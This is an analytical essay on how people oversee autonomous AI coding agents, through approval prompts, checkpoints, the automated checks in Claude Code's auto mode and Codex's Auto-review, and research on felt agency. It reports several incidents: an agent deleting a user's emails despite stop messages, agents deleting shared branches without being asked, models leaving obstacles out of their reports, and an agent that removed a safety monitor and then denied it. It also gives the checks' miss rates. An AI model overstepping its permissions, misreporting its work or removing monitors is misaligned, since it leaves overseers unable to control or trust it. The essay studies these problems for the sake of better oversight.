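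The figures also don't prove that experience changes people's habits. People who are comfortable with agents may be more likely to keep using them for 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users learning to configure the product to match preferences they already had.

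Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3 per cent said they check the result once the agent has finished. Agents are harder to watch when one hands parts of the job to others that work at the same time. One interviewee said users can't really tell what these sub-agents are doing or what instructions they follow.

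### The inbox deletion

Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, was the safety researcher whose agent ignored her instruction to "confirm before acting". She described the incident on X in February 2026. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's computer. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw and programs derived from it as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

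By her account, Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she believed its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation because a model can process only so much text at once. The agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction. It began deleting emails and kept going when she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

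Yue's instruction was clear and narrow, but it existed only as text in the conversation, where the software could drop it. A software rule requiring a click before any deletion would have survived compaction. Her test could not have exposed the problem because the test inbox, unlike her real one, was too small to fill the model's memory.

Yue's attempts to stop the agent failed for a related reason. A "stop" message is more text for the model to process, and the model may process it late or continue anyway. A command that ends the program works regardless of the model's output, but the user has to be able to reach it. Yue could message the agent from her phone but apparently couldn't shut it down. Machines with held controls avoid this problem by stopping when the signal disappears, but that doesn't suit an agent that runs for hours with nobody there to hold a button.

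A limit on the number of actions gives some protection even when nobody is watching. If an agent deletes two emails a second and its owner needs a minute to reach the computer, 120 emails are gone by the time it stops. If the software pauses for confirmation after every ten deletions, the owner can lose at most ten.

### Checkpoints and undo

A checkpoint can be a planned pause at which a person reviews the work so far. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at a random point in a task that would take a person T hours, and a person reviews the work n times at equal intervals, including once at the end. On average, the agent builds on the mistake for

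T / (2n)

hours' worth of work before anyone sees it. With a 27-hour task and a single review at the end, that is 13.5 hours. With nine reviews, it is 1.5. This assumes that the reviewer always spots the mistake, and that the agent waits for an answer each time.

Spacing reviews equally is rarely best, because some moments matter more than others. A review just before an agent sends an email or changes a live database can prevent harm that a later review could only discover. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues that treated where to place checkpoints in a task as a scheduling problem. The study's 48 participants preferred to confirm at intermediate points rather than only at the end.

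Programmers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved state they can return to. In September 2025 Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, which saves the state of the files before each user instruction. The user can then restore the files, the conversation or both. At launch, checkpoints covered changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not those made by shell commands, so they could not recover a file the agent had deleted with a shell command. The experimental file system YoloFS can also undo file changes made by shell commands, but it cannot undo emails or payments.

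An undo command is therefore a good reason to give broad consent for editing code, but not for sending messages or spending money. It also helps only if the user notices that something has gone wrong.

### What an agent leaves out of its report

Someone who approves a plan and returns hours later often starts by reading the agent's summary of what it did. If the summary leaves out a problem, the person may accept work they would otherwise have rejected.

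OpenAI reported such omissions in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026. The two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

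Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare this year's sales with last year's. The agent can't find last year's file, uses the one from the year before that, and reports that sales rose by 12 per cent. Every action was within the agent's permissions, and a reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find it correct. The manager needed to know that a file was missing, and could have learned this only from the agent's report or a record of its actions.

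OpenAI's result also shows that counting improper actions is not enough to judge whether a new model is safer to leave working alone, because a model can take fewer of them and still make the person's final review less informative.

Many programmers already look beyond the summary. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9 per cent manually reviewed the agent's changes, 67.0 per cent looked at its reasoning or logs, and 39.1 per cent used another tool or agent to check its work. 62.6 per cent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes.

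Reading the full log of a long task could take hours and use up much of the time the agent saved. The surrounding software could instead produce a shorter list of every command that failed and every file the agent could not find. The manager in the example would then see that the sales file was missing, even if the model's output never mentioned it.

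## Software that judges what the user authorised

A standing rule can permit a command by name, but it can't account for why the agent is running it. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review use a second model to do that. Before a risky action runs, this model compares it with the user's request and allows or blocks it, usually without involving the user. Anthropic described auto mode as a new option in March 2026. According to its current documentation, interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise.

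Fixed rules can express only a small part of what programmers want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code in plain language with the program's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6 per cent of the programmers' rules, and human labels suggested the true share was much lower. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't check.

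### From a proposed action to a verdict

Most of an agent's actions never reach the second model. In the design that Anthropic described in March, an action goes through these steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run at once. So do actions that match the user's own narrow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
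3. Everything else goes to the second model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise the model goes over the same material again, reasoning step by step, and gives a final verdict.
5. If the verdict is still to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the refusal.
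6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running with no way to ask anyone, the software ends the run.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands, because they may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the check can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

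Anthropic also tried a version that received only the commands. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things the user had clearly asked for. The user's words therefore affect the verdict, and without them the check judges only whether a command is dangerous in general.

### Serving the goal and having permission

Programmers divide their work into branches, separate lines of development within a project. Each programmer has local branches, and a shared server holds remote ones that colleagues may depend on. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

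The deletion was related to the user's goal, since it would have left fewer old branches. But the user hadn't mentioned the shared server and may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Anthropic instructs auto mode's check to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

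This problem differs from the one facing a robot arm that has to infer which cup its user wants. An agent can identify the goal correctly and still choose a means that the user would refuse. The cases below come from Anthropic's descriptions of the check:

| What the user asked for | What the agent does | Does it serve the goal? | Did the user allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Deletes branches on the shared server | Yes | No, the user may have meant local branches |
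| "Cancel my job" | Deletes the job with the most similar name | Only if it is the right job | No, the user hadn't identified that job |
| Read-only access to billing | Picks a role with full administrative control | Yes | No, the role permits far more than reading |
| "Force-push this branch" | Force-pushes the branch | Yes | Yes, the user named the exact action |

Under Anthropic's current rules, a user's request overrides a block only if it directly and specifically describes the action the agent is about to take. A request to "clean up the repo" therefore does not authorise a force-push, which replaces the shared copy of a branch and can erase other people's work.

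Some blocks should hold even when the user specifically asks for the action. The built-in example is sending private data to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The two kinds of block resemble an aircraft's soft and hard limits, except that getting past a soft block takes a specific request rather than a harder pull on the controls.

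The distinction between goal and permission is easy to lose when one agent hands work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so any task it gets looks authorised. The check therefore also reviews the task at handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user said.

Software could instead decide what a task needs before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests models that infer permissions from the task. With RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, 21 per cent of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. With Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 11 per cent did, but Haiku's looser permissions left more risk. Checking each action as it comes up avoids having to predict every permission at the start, but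 the trade-off between granting too much and too little remains.

### What the check gets wrong

Anthropic's March 2026 tests measured both kinds of error, using real, ordinary tool calls by its employees and real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user authorised.

| Test set | Error counted | Quick pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
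| 52 overreaching actions | Overreaching action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower pass cut the wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40, but more than doubled the misses. It reviews only actions that the quick pass has flagged, so the extra misses must come from correct blocks that it overturned. These account for about 10 of the 17 percentage points.

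In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it, which is the question it was built to answer. In one example, it accepted an instruction to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In another, it treated a single earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. These errors differ from those of a tired user, who may approve a deletion without noticing it.

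The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overreach that everybody missed. Anthropic has since moved the check to a newer model by default and given it more information about the project, so the current rate may differ.

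The check wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then among 10,000 actions the check would stop about eight of the ten overreaching ones and wrongly block 40 harmless ones, so roughly five of every six blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job, and the user may never notice. But they make the number of blocks a poor measure of safety. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but some of those refusals were probably false alarms.

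### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. Its documentation, *Auto-review*, describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Codex's sandbox stays the same, but a separate agent decides whether to approve requests to run something outside it, instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

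They argue that the reviewer should be separate from the main agent because the main agent is trained to finish the user's task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should run.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts with read-only commands. It could find out where the name of job "abc123" came from, for example. Anthropic withholds the agent's own account of the work from its check, and found that adding the agent's messages and tool results made the check worse at catching overreach. That result may not carry over to OpenAI's reviewer, which uses a different model and different instructions.

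Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a denied action. The reviewer checks the retry too, taking the user's approval into account, but may refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had also approved, which shows that it rarely blocks requests users would approve. This is weaker evidence of good judgement, since users often approve requests out of habit. Auto-review also denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overreach. Anthropic's March figures imply a rate of 83 per cent for its reviewer, but the two rates don't show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI wrote its own cases. Both companies also test their reviewers against deliberate attacks, some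 of which have succeeded.

Auto-review doesn't examine actions inside the sandbox, and auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review. A bad edit within these limits reaches the user only as part of the finished work.

### Harm in real sessions

Among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of those under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is the closest thing to evidence from everyday use. Anthropic drew the sessions from May and June 2026, only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages count harm with a severity of 7 or more, but auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

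These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Anthropic didn't publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

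Differences in the work could bias the comparison in either direction. Cautious users may have stayed in manual mode for their riskiest jobs, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But agents in auto mode run for longer between interruptions, so they may have more chances to do harm in each session, which would make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is.

### Whose reading of the request counts

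On a favourable reading of this evidence, the check applies the user's intent more reliably than the user does. Anthropic's paid testers got worse as their sessions went on, while the check stayed steady. The check also uses the user's own words each time, which a person answering the eightieth prompt of the day may not do. On this reading, the user gave the important signal when they wrote the request, and the prompts added little.

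On a less favourable reading, the human now supplies only the first instruction, and a company's model decides what it meant. Anthropic trains both the agent and the check, so the two may misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. It also writes the default rules about what counts as dangerous and which destinations to trust. Users can change many of these rules, but few are likely to study them. When the check wrongly allows an action, no prompt appears, so the user has no particular moment to object.

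Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. If the agent asked "local branches only, or the shared ones too?", the user could answer in a few words. Without that answer, the check has to infer which branches the user meant from a request that didn't specify.

Each reading fits a different kind of request. If the user writes "force-push this branch", the check has little to interpret, and the user's signal governs the outcome almost as directly as a click would. If the user writes "clean up the PR", the model makes much of the decision, and most of the errors in Anthropic's own tests came from requests of this kind. Users can therefore gain some control by writing more specific requests, without answering more prompts.

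The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog in August 2026 that he accepted auto mode as better than constant approval. He pointed out that the check would still have allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. That protection works even if every model gets the request wrong, but it also prevents agents from doing work that needs such access, such as repairing a production database.

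Some customers follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on live systems and verifies each tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him. Users can also write rules that require a prompt for certain commands, and auto mode follows them. These rules reserve users' attention for a few decisions they picked in advance, but this depends on their having foreseen which decisions would matter.

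### Intent in OpenAI's Model Spec

Training can make an agent less likely to propose overreach, which a reviewer catches only after the agent has proposed it. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent the foundation of this approach.

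OpenAI wants its models to understand what people are trying to achieve as well as what they literally ask for, because instructions can't cover every situation. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's rule that the agent's own choices are unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But OpenAI also limits how a model may act on that understanding. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

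For the old branches, this would mean reading the goal broadly and the permission narrowly. The agent can infer that the user wants a tidier project and point out that the shared server has old branches too, but it would wait for an answer before deleting those. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec does say that the model should seek clarification when it needs to, and that it should not get round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

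"Human intent" in the Spec also includes the intent of OpenAI and developers. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Users can now explicitly override the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. That principle used to be at the highest level of authority, which only OpenAI can change. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though he noted that it may make little practical difference given what users could already do.

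Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

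## Measuring what the human contributes

When software does much of the checking, it is harder to tell what the person still adds. A designer can measure how much the person's answers change outcomes, how much information the answers contain, or how much control the person feels. These measures can give different results. For example, a user who refuses prompts at random gives the machine plenty of information but stops danger only by luck. A user who feels fully in charge may have no effect on the outcome.

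### Telling dangerous commands from harmless ones

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report the one they are looking for. At an approval prompt, the dangerous command is the signal, so refusing one is a hit, approving one is a miss, and refusing a harmless command is a false alarm.

The theory assumes that each command gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression of danger. Impressions from harmless commands form a bell curve around a low average. Those from dangerous commands form an equally wide curve around a higher average, and the two curves overlap. The reviewer refuses any command whose impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

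d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of command apart at all.

Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3 per cent of all prompts. Since nearly all prompts are harmless, 3 per cent can stand in for the false-alarm rate:

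d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

A reviewer with this sensitivity would pick out the dangerous command from a pair, one dangerous and one harmless, about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. With a neutral threshold, the reviewer would refuse about 65 per cent of dangerous commands and 35 per cent of harmless ones. The low hit rate therefore comes partly from weak discrimination and partly from a strong tendency to approve commands.

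This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people. The testers' d′ would be 0.2 if they refused 10 per cent of harmless commands, and 1.2 if they refused 1 per cent.

The bell curves may also be the wrong model. Suppose a tester reads 11 per cent of prompts, judges those perfectly, and refuses 3 per cent of the rest at random. That tester would refuse about 14 per cent of dangerous commands, much as the real testers did. Clearer prompts would help a reviewer who reads every prompt but understands little, but they wouldn't help one who rarely reads them.

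The effect of fatigue is just as hard to interpret. The testers' hit rate fell from about 17 to 5 per cent over a long session. If their false-alarm rate stayed at 3 per cent, d′ fell from 0.9 to 0.2, so they had become worse at recognising danger. But if it dropped to 0.5 per cent, d′ did not change, and they had only become more reluctant to refuse.

### When danger is rare

At the observed rates, a person who reviewed 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, would stop one or two of the ten and refuse about 300 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. In terms of costs, it is

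β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the share of commands that are dangerous. The reviewer should refuse a command only if their impression of it is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous command as from a harmless one.

Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The table gives the refusal rates that would keep the total cost lowest for a reviewer with a d′ of 0.8 and for one with a d′ of 3:

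| Share of commands that are dangerous | d′ = 0.8: dangerous refused | d′ = 0.8: harmless refused | d′ = 3: dangerous refused | d′ = 3: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 35% | 93% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.05% | 77% | 1.2% |

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the weaker reviewer does best by approving almost everything. Routine approval can therefore be reasonable when the user can't judge the prompts, and telling that user to be more careful would mostly add false alarms. A prompt that made the danger easier to see would raise d′, and a human check could then be useful even when danger is rare.

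This result is calculated, and people may not adjust their thresholds this way. The result also depends heavily on how harmful a miss is. If a command could erase a company's only copy of its data, a miss might be a million times as harmful as a false alarm, and even a weak reviewer should refuse the command at the slightest doubt.

### How much information an approval contains

Information theory measures how uncertain an answer is before the person gives it. For a yes-or-no answer with a probability r of refusal, the uncertainty in bits is

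H = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

A yes-or-no answer can contain the most information, 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. If users refuse 3 per cent of permission requests, each answer contains at most about 0.19 bits. If they refuse 39 per cent of plans, each answer contains at most about 0.96 bits, five times as much.

These figures are upper limits because they count every refusal, including random ones. Only information about danger matters for safety. If one command in 200 is dangerous and users refuse 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and 3 per cent of harmless ones, an answer gives less than a thousandth of a bit of information about whether the command is dangerous, which removes under 2 per cent of the uncertainty. The other refusals may still help the agent, for example by steering it away from an approach the user dislikes.

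The same caution applies to plans, since someone may reject a plan for its colour scheme and overlook the step that deletes the customer records.

### The machine's share of a human decision

A person's answer may also just repeat what a machine recommended. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much of the outcome comes from the person alone. They call it causal responsibility, which is separate from legal blame. In full, it is

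Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action that finally happens, Y₁ to Yₘ are the data the machine collects, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome beforehand, and the top line is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the machine did. Their model attributes that remainder to the person. If the machine gives a single recommendation Y and the person makes the final choice X, the formula becomes

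Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Suppose a checking program recommends blocking half of an agent's actions and allowing the other half, and the person overrules one in ten of each kind. The person's choices are still evenly split between blocking and allowing, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the person's share is 47 per cent. If the person overrules one in 100, the share is 8 per cent, and if they overrule none, it is zero.

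A high score doesn't mean the person's judgement is good. Someone who ignored the recommendations and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. Someone who overruled one recommendation in 1,000, and was right each time, would score about 1 per cent even if those decisions prevented every serious accident.

The score also depends on what we count as the outcome. Suppose an agent proposes one of 64 equally likely commands with no recommendation attached, and the user refuses 3 per cent of proposals, regardless of the command. If the outcome is only whether the command runs, the user's share is 100 per cent. If it also includes which command runs, the user supplies 0.19 of about 6 bits of uncertainty, or 3 per cent. The second figure describes an approval prompt better, because the agent has already chosen everything except whether to go ahead.

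### Why the final say can count for little

Douer and Meyer applied their model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a human operator decides whether to fire. The operator has some independent evidence and can overrule the machine in either direction. But if the machine is much more accurate, a sensible operator will usually follow it, so its classification largely determines the decision.

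In Douer and Meyer's main example, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent once the machine's d′ was more than double the operator's, and almost to zero once it was more than triple. Requiring the operator to authorise each attack produced the same share as letting the operator veto it, because the operator used the same information in both cases. However, Douer and Meyer left out time, so their comparison doesn't account for the possibility that a veto comes too late.

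Anthropic's March tests of auto mode imply a d′ of about 3.6 for its automated check, which blocked 83 per cent of overreaching actions and 0.4 per cent of ordinary ones. This d′ is more than four times the rough estimate for human reviewers, though the ratio is only a guide because the two estimates come from different commands. If a user like Anthropic's testers saw the check's result before answering, the model suggests that the user should nearly always follow it, so the user's click would add almost nothing.

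The operator's share rises when the operator's priorities differ from those of the machine's designers. It also rises when the operator knows something the machine can't detect, as when someone using a defibrillator sees a bystander touching the patient. A user given information the check lacks, such as whether colleagues still need an old branch, would therefore contribute more than one who only reviews the same text.

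### Sorting rectangles with a second opinion

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students, who played factory inspectors and decided whether rectangles came from an intact batch or from a defective one that was taller on average. Heights in the two batches overlapped, and a red or green light showed how a machine classified each rectangle. The researchers set the accuracy of both the student and the machine at a d′ of either 1 or 2.3. They calculated each student's actual share from the student's choices.

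| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The gap was largest when weak judges had an accurate machine. They overruled it much more than they should have, so the combined d′ of human and machine was 2.0, below the machine's own 2.3. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. A designer who tried only to raise the human share could therefore make a system less accurate.

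Users of coding agents seem to do the reverse and approve almost everything, but the conditions differ. Forty per cent of the rectangles were defective, and students learned after each decision whether it was right, whereas a user who approves a harmful command may not find out for weeks.

The students also rated how much they had contributed. After rescaling, their ratings followed their actual shares fairly closely, but their opinion of the machine influenced the ratings more than their actual shares did.

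### Feeling in control

Without such feedback, a person's feeling of control is a less reliable guide. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people can feel they did something they did not do, and they can fail to feel responsible for something they did.

The simplest way to measure people's sense of control is to ask them to rate it. Intentional binding is an indirect measure based on how people perceive time. When people deliberately press a button that causes a beep, they tend to experience the press and the beep as closer together than they were. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which a gap of 250 milliseconds seemed about 43 milliseconds shorter. Other studies have found that the gap seems longer after an involuntary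 movement, such as when a machine moves the person's finger. Many researchers therefore take a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise steered an aircraft away from others at four levels of automation. At the lowest level, they chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. At the second, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also entered the heading, and the person only pressed the button. At the highest, they only watched.

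With each step up in automation, people rated their control lower and perceived a longer gap between the command and its result. At the third level, which closely resembles an approval prompt, people pressed the final button but felt less in control than when they chose the heading themselves. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a related experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more options, and least with only one.

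Some help can leave the feeling of control intact. In a second experiment by Coyle and colleagues, 24 people moved a mouse pointer to a target while software pulled the pointer towards it. A mild pull left binding unchanged, although people's comments suggested they had noticed the help. A medium pull reduced binding. A stronger pull, which carried the pointer to the target even if the hand stopped, reduced it no further. The feeling of control may drop suddenly once help passes a certain point, but estimates varied widely between people, and the overall difference only just reached statistical significance.

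### More control with fewer working commands

People can also feel more in control when a machine follows fewer of their commands. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students use two keys to steer a moving dot into a box. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly toward the box, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned it away.

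At the two longer delays, the computer ignored 44 and 50 per cent of key presses in these assisted trials. The students reached the box faster and rated their control higher than when every press worked. Only one of the 17 noticed that many presses had no effect while the dot headed for the box. At the shortest delay, when they could easily connect each press with its effect, the assistance did not change their ratings.

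Wen and colleagues conclude that people infer how much control they have partly from whether they succeed. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) supports this. Participants moved a dot to a target that changed colour unpredictably, and the target's colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success. They felt more in control of the dot after successes than after failures, although they had acted almost identically in both.

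An AI agent often responds slowly and usually succeeds, so its user may feel in control for the same reason. The students' goal was simple and the computer always knew it, so in one sense the assistance did serve their intent. If an agent has misunderstood the goal, the same feeling could keep its user from checking.

### Instructing a computer to act

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, October 2026) reports two experiments on giving a computer an order. In the second, people moved a character left or right to win points. When they pressed an arrow key, the computer spoke that direction and moved the character that way. If they pressed the space bar instead, the computer picked the direction at random.

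In the data from 47 people, binding occurred between the key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction didn't affect the binding. But when asked directly, people mostly judged that they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and that they hadn't if they had pressed the space bar. They denied causing it even when the random direction won them points, so success alone doesn't explain their answers.

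Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility should prompt them to reflect instead of relying on instinct. The lack of binding is weaker evidence than the direct judgements, because the second gap began with the computer's voice instead of the person's movement. The program was also much simpler than an AI agent, which fills in many details even when the request is specific.

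When people write with AI, who asks the questions may affect how much control they feel. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to emails without AI, by writing prompts for an AI, or by answering the AI's questions. They felt less agency and control when they answered questions than in either other condition. Approval prompts also make the user answer questions that the machine chose.

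People may judge their agency more broadly over months of use. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation. Many said that AI had made them more capable, and errors seldom discouraged them. One business owner kept using a chatbot that had repeatedly told her an investor presentation was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, warn that feeling more capable may not mean having more lasting ability or power.

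### Does intentional binding measure agency?

Researchers disagree about what the compressed time gap means. In Berberian's experiment, the gap tended to be shorter when the ratings were higher, with an average correlation of −0.84. But each person's correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation, and both measures could change with the level of automation without measuring the same feeling.

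The main alternative is that binding reflects a belief that one event caused another, whoever acted. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*. They used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt with and without a deliberate action, and binding was the same size in both cases. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* also describes Berberian's result partly as a weaker perceived link between cause and effect.

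*The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control* (Caspar, Desantis and colleagues, 2016) supports binding as a measure of agency. It found that binding depends on what happens between the action and the outcome. Participants moved a finger, which made a robot hand move and triggered a tone. Binding was stronger for the tone they had learned to expect, but only if the robot moved the same finger they had. A simple association between the action and the tone would not explain this, though a more detailed belief about causes might.

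Bergström and colleagues (2022) say it is unclear whether objective measures such as binding concern control in the same sense as people's own reports do. A designer shouldn't use binding alone to show that users are in charge. Even a perfect measure of felt control would not show whether a user can recognise a dangerous command.

### Keeping the skill to judge

Recognising one takes knowledge that people often gain by doing the work themselves. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as machines take over more of a job, operators get less practice but still have to step in when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its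 evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured learning directly. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers did short tasks using a Python library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

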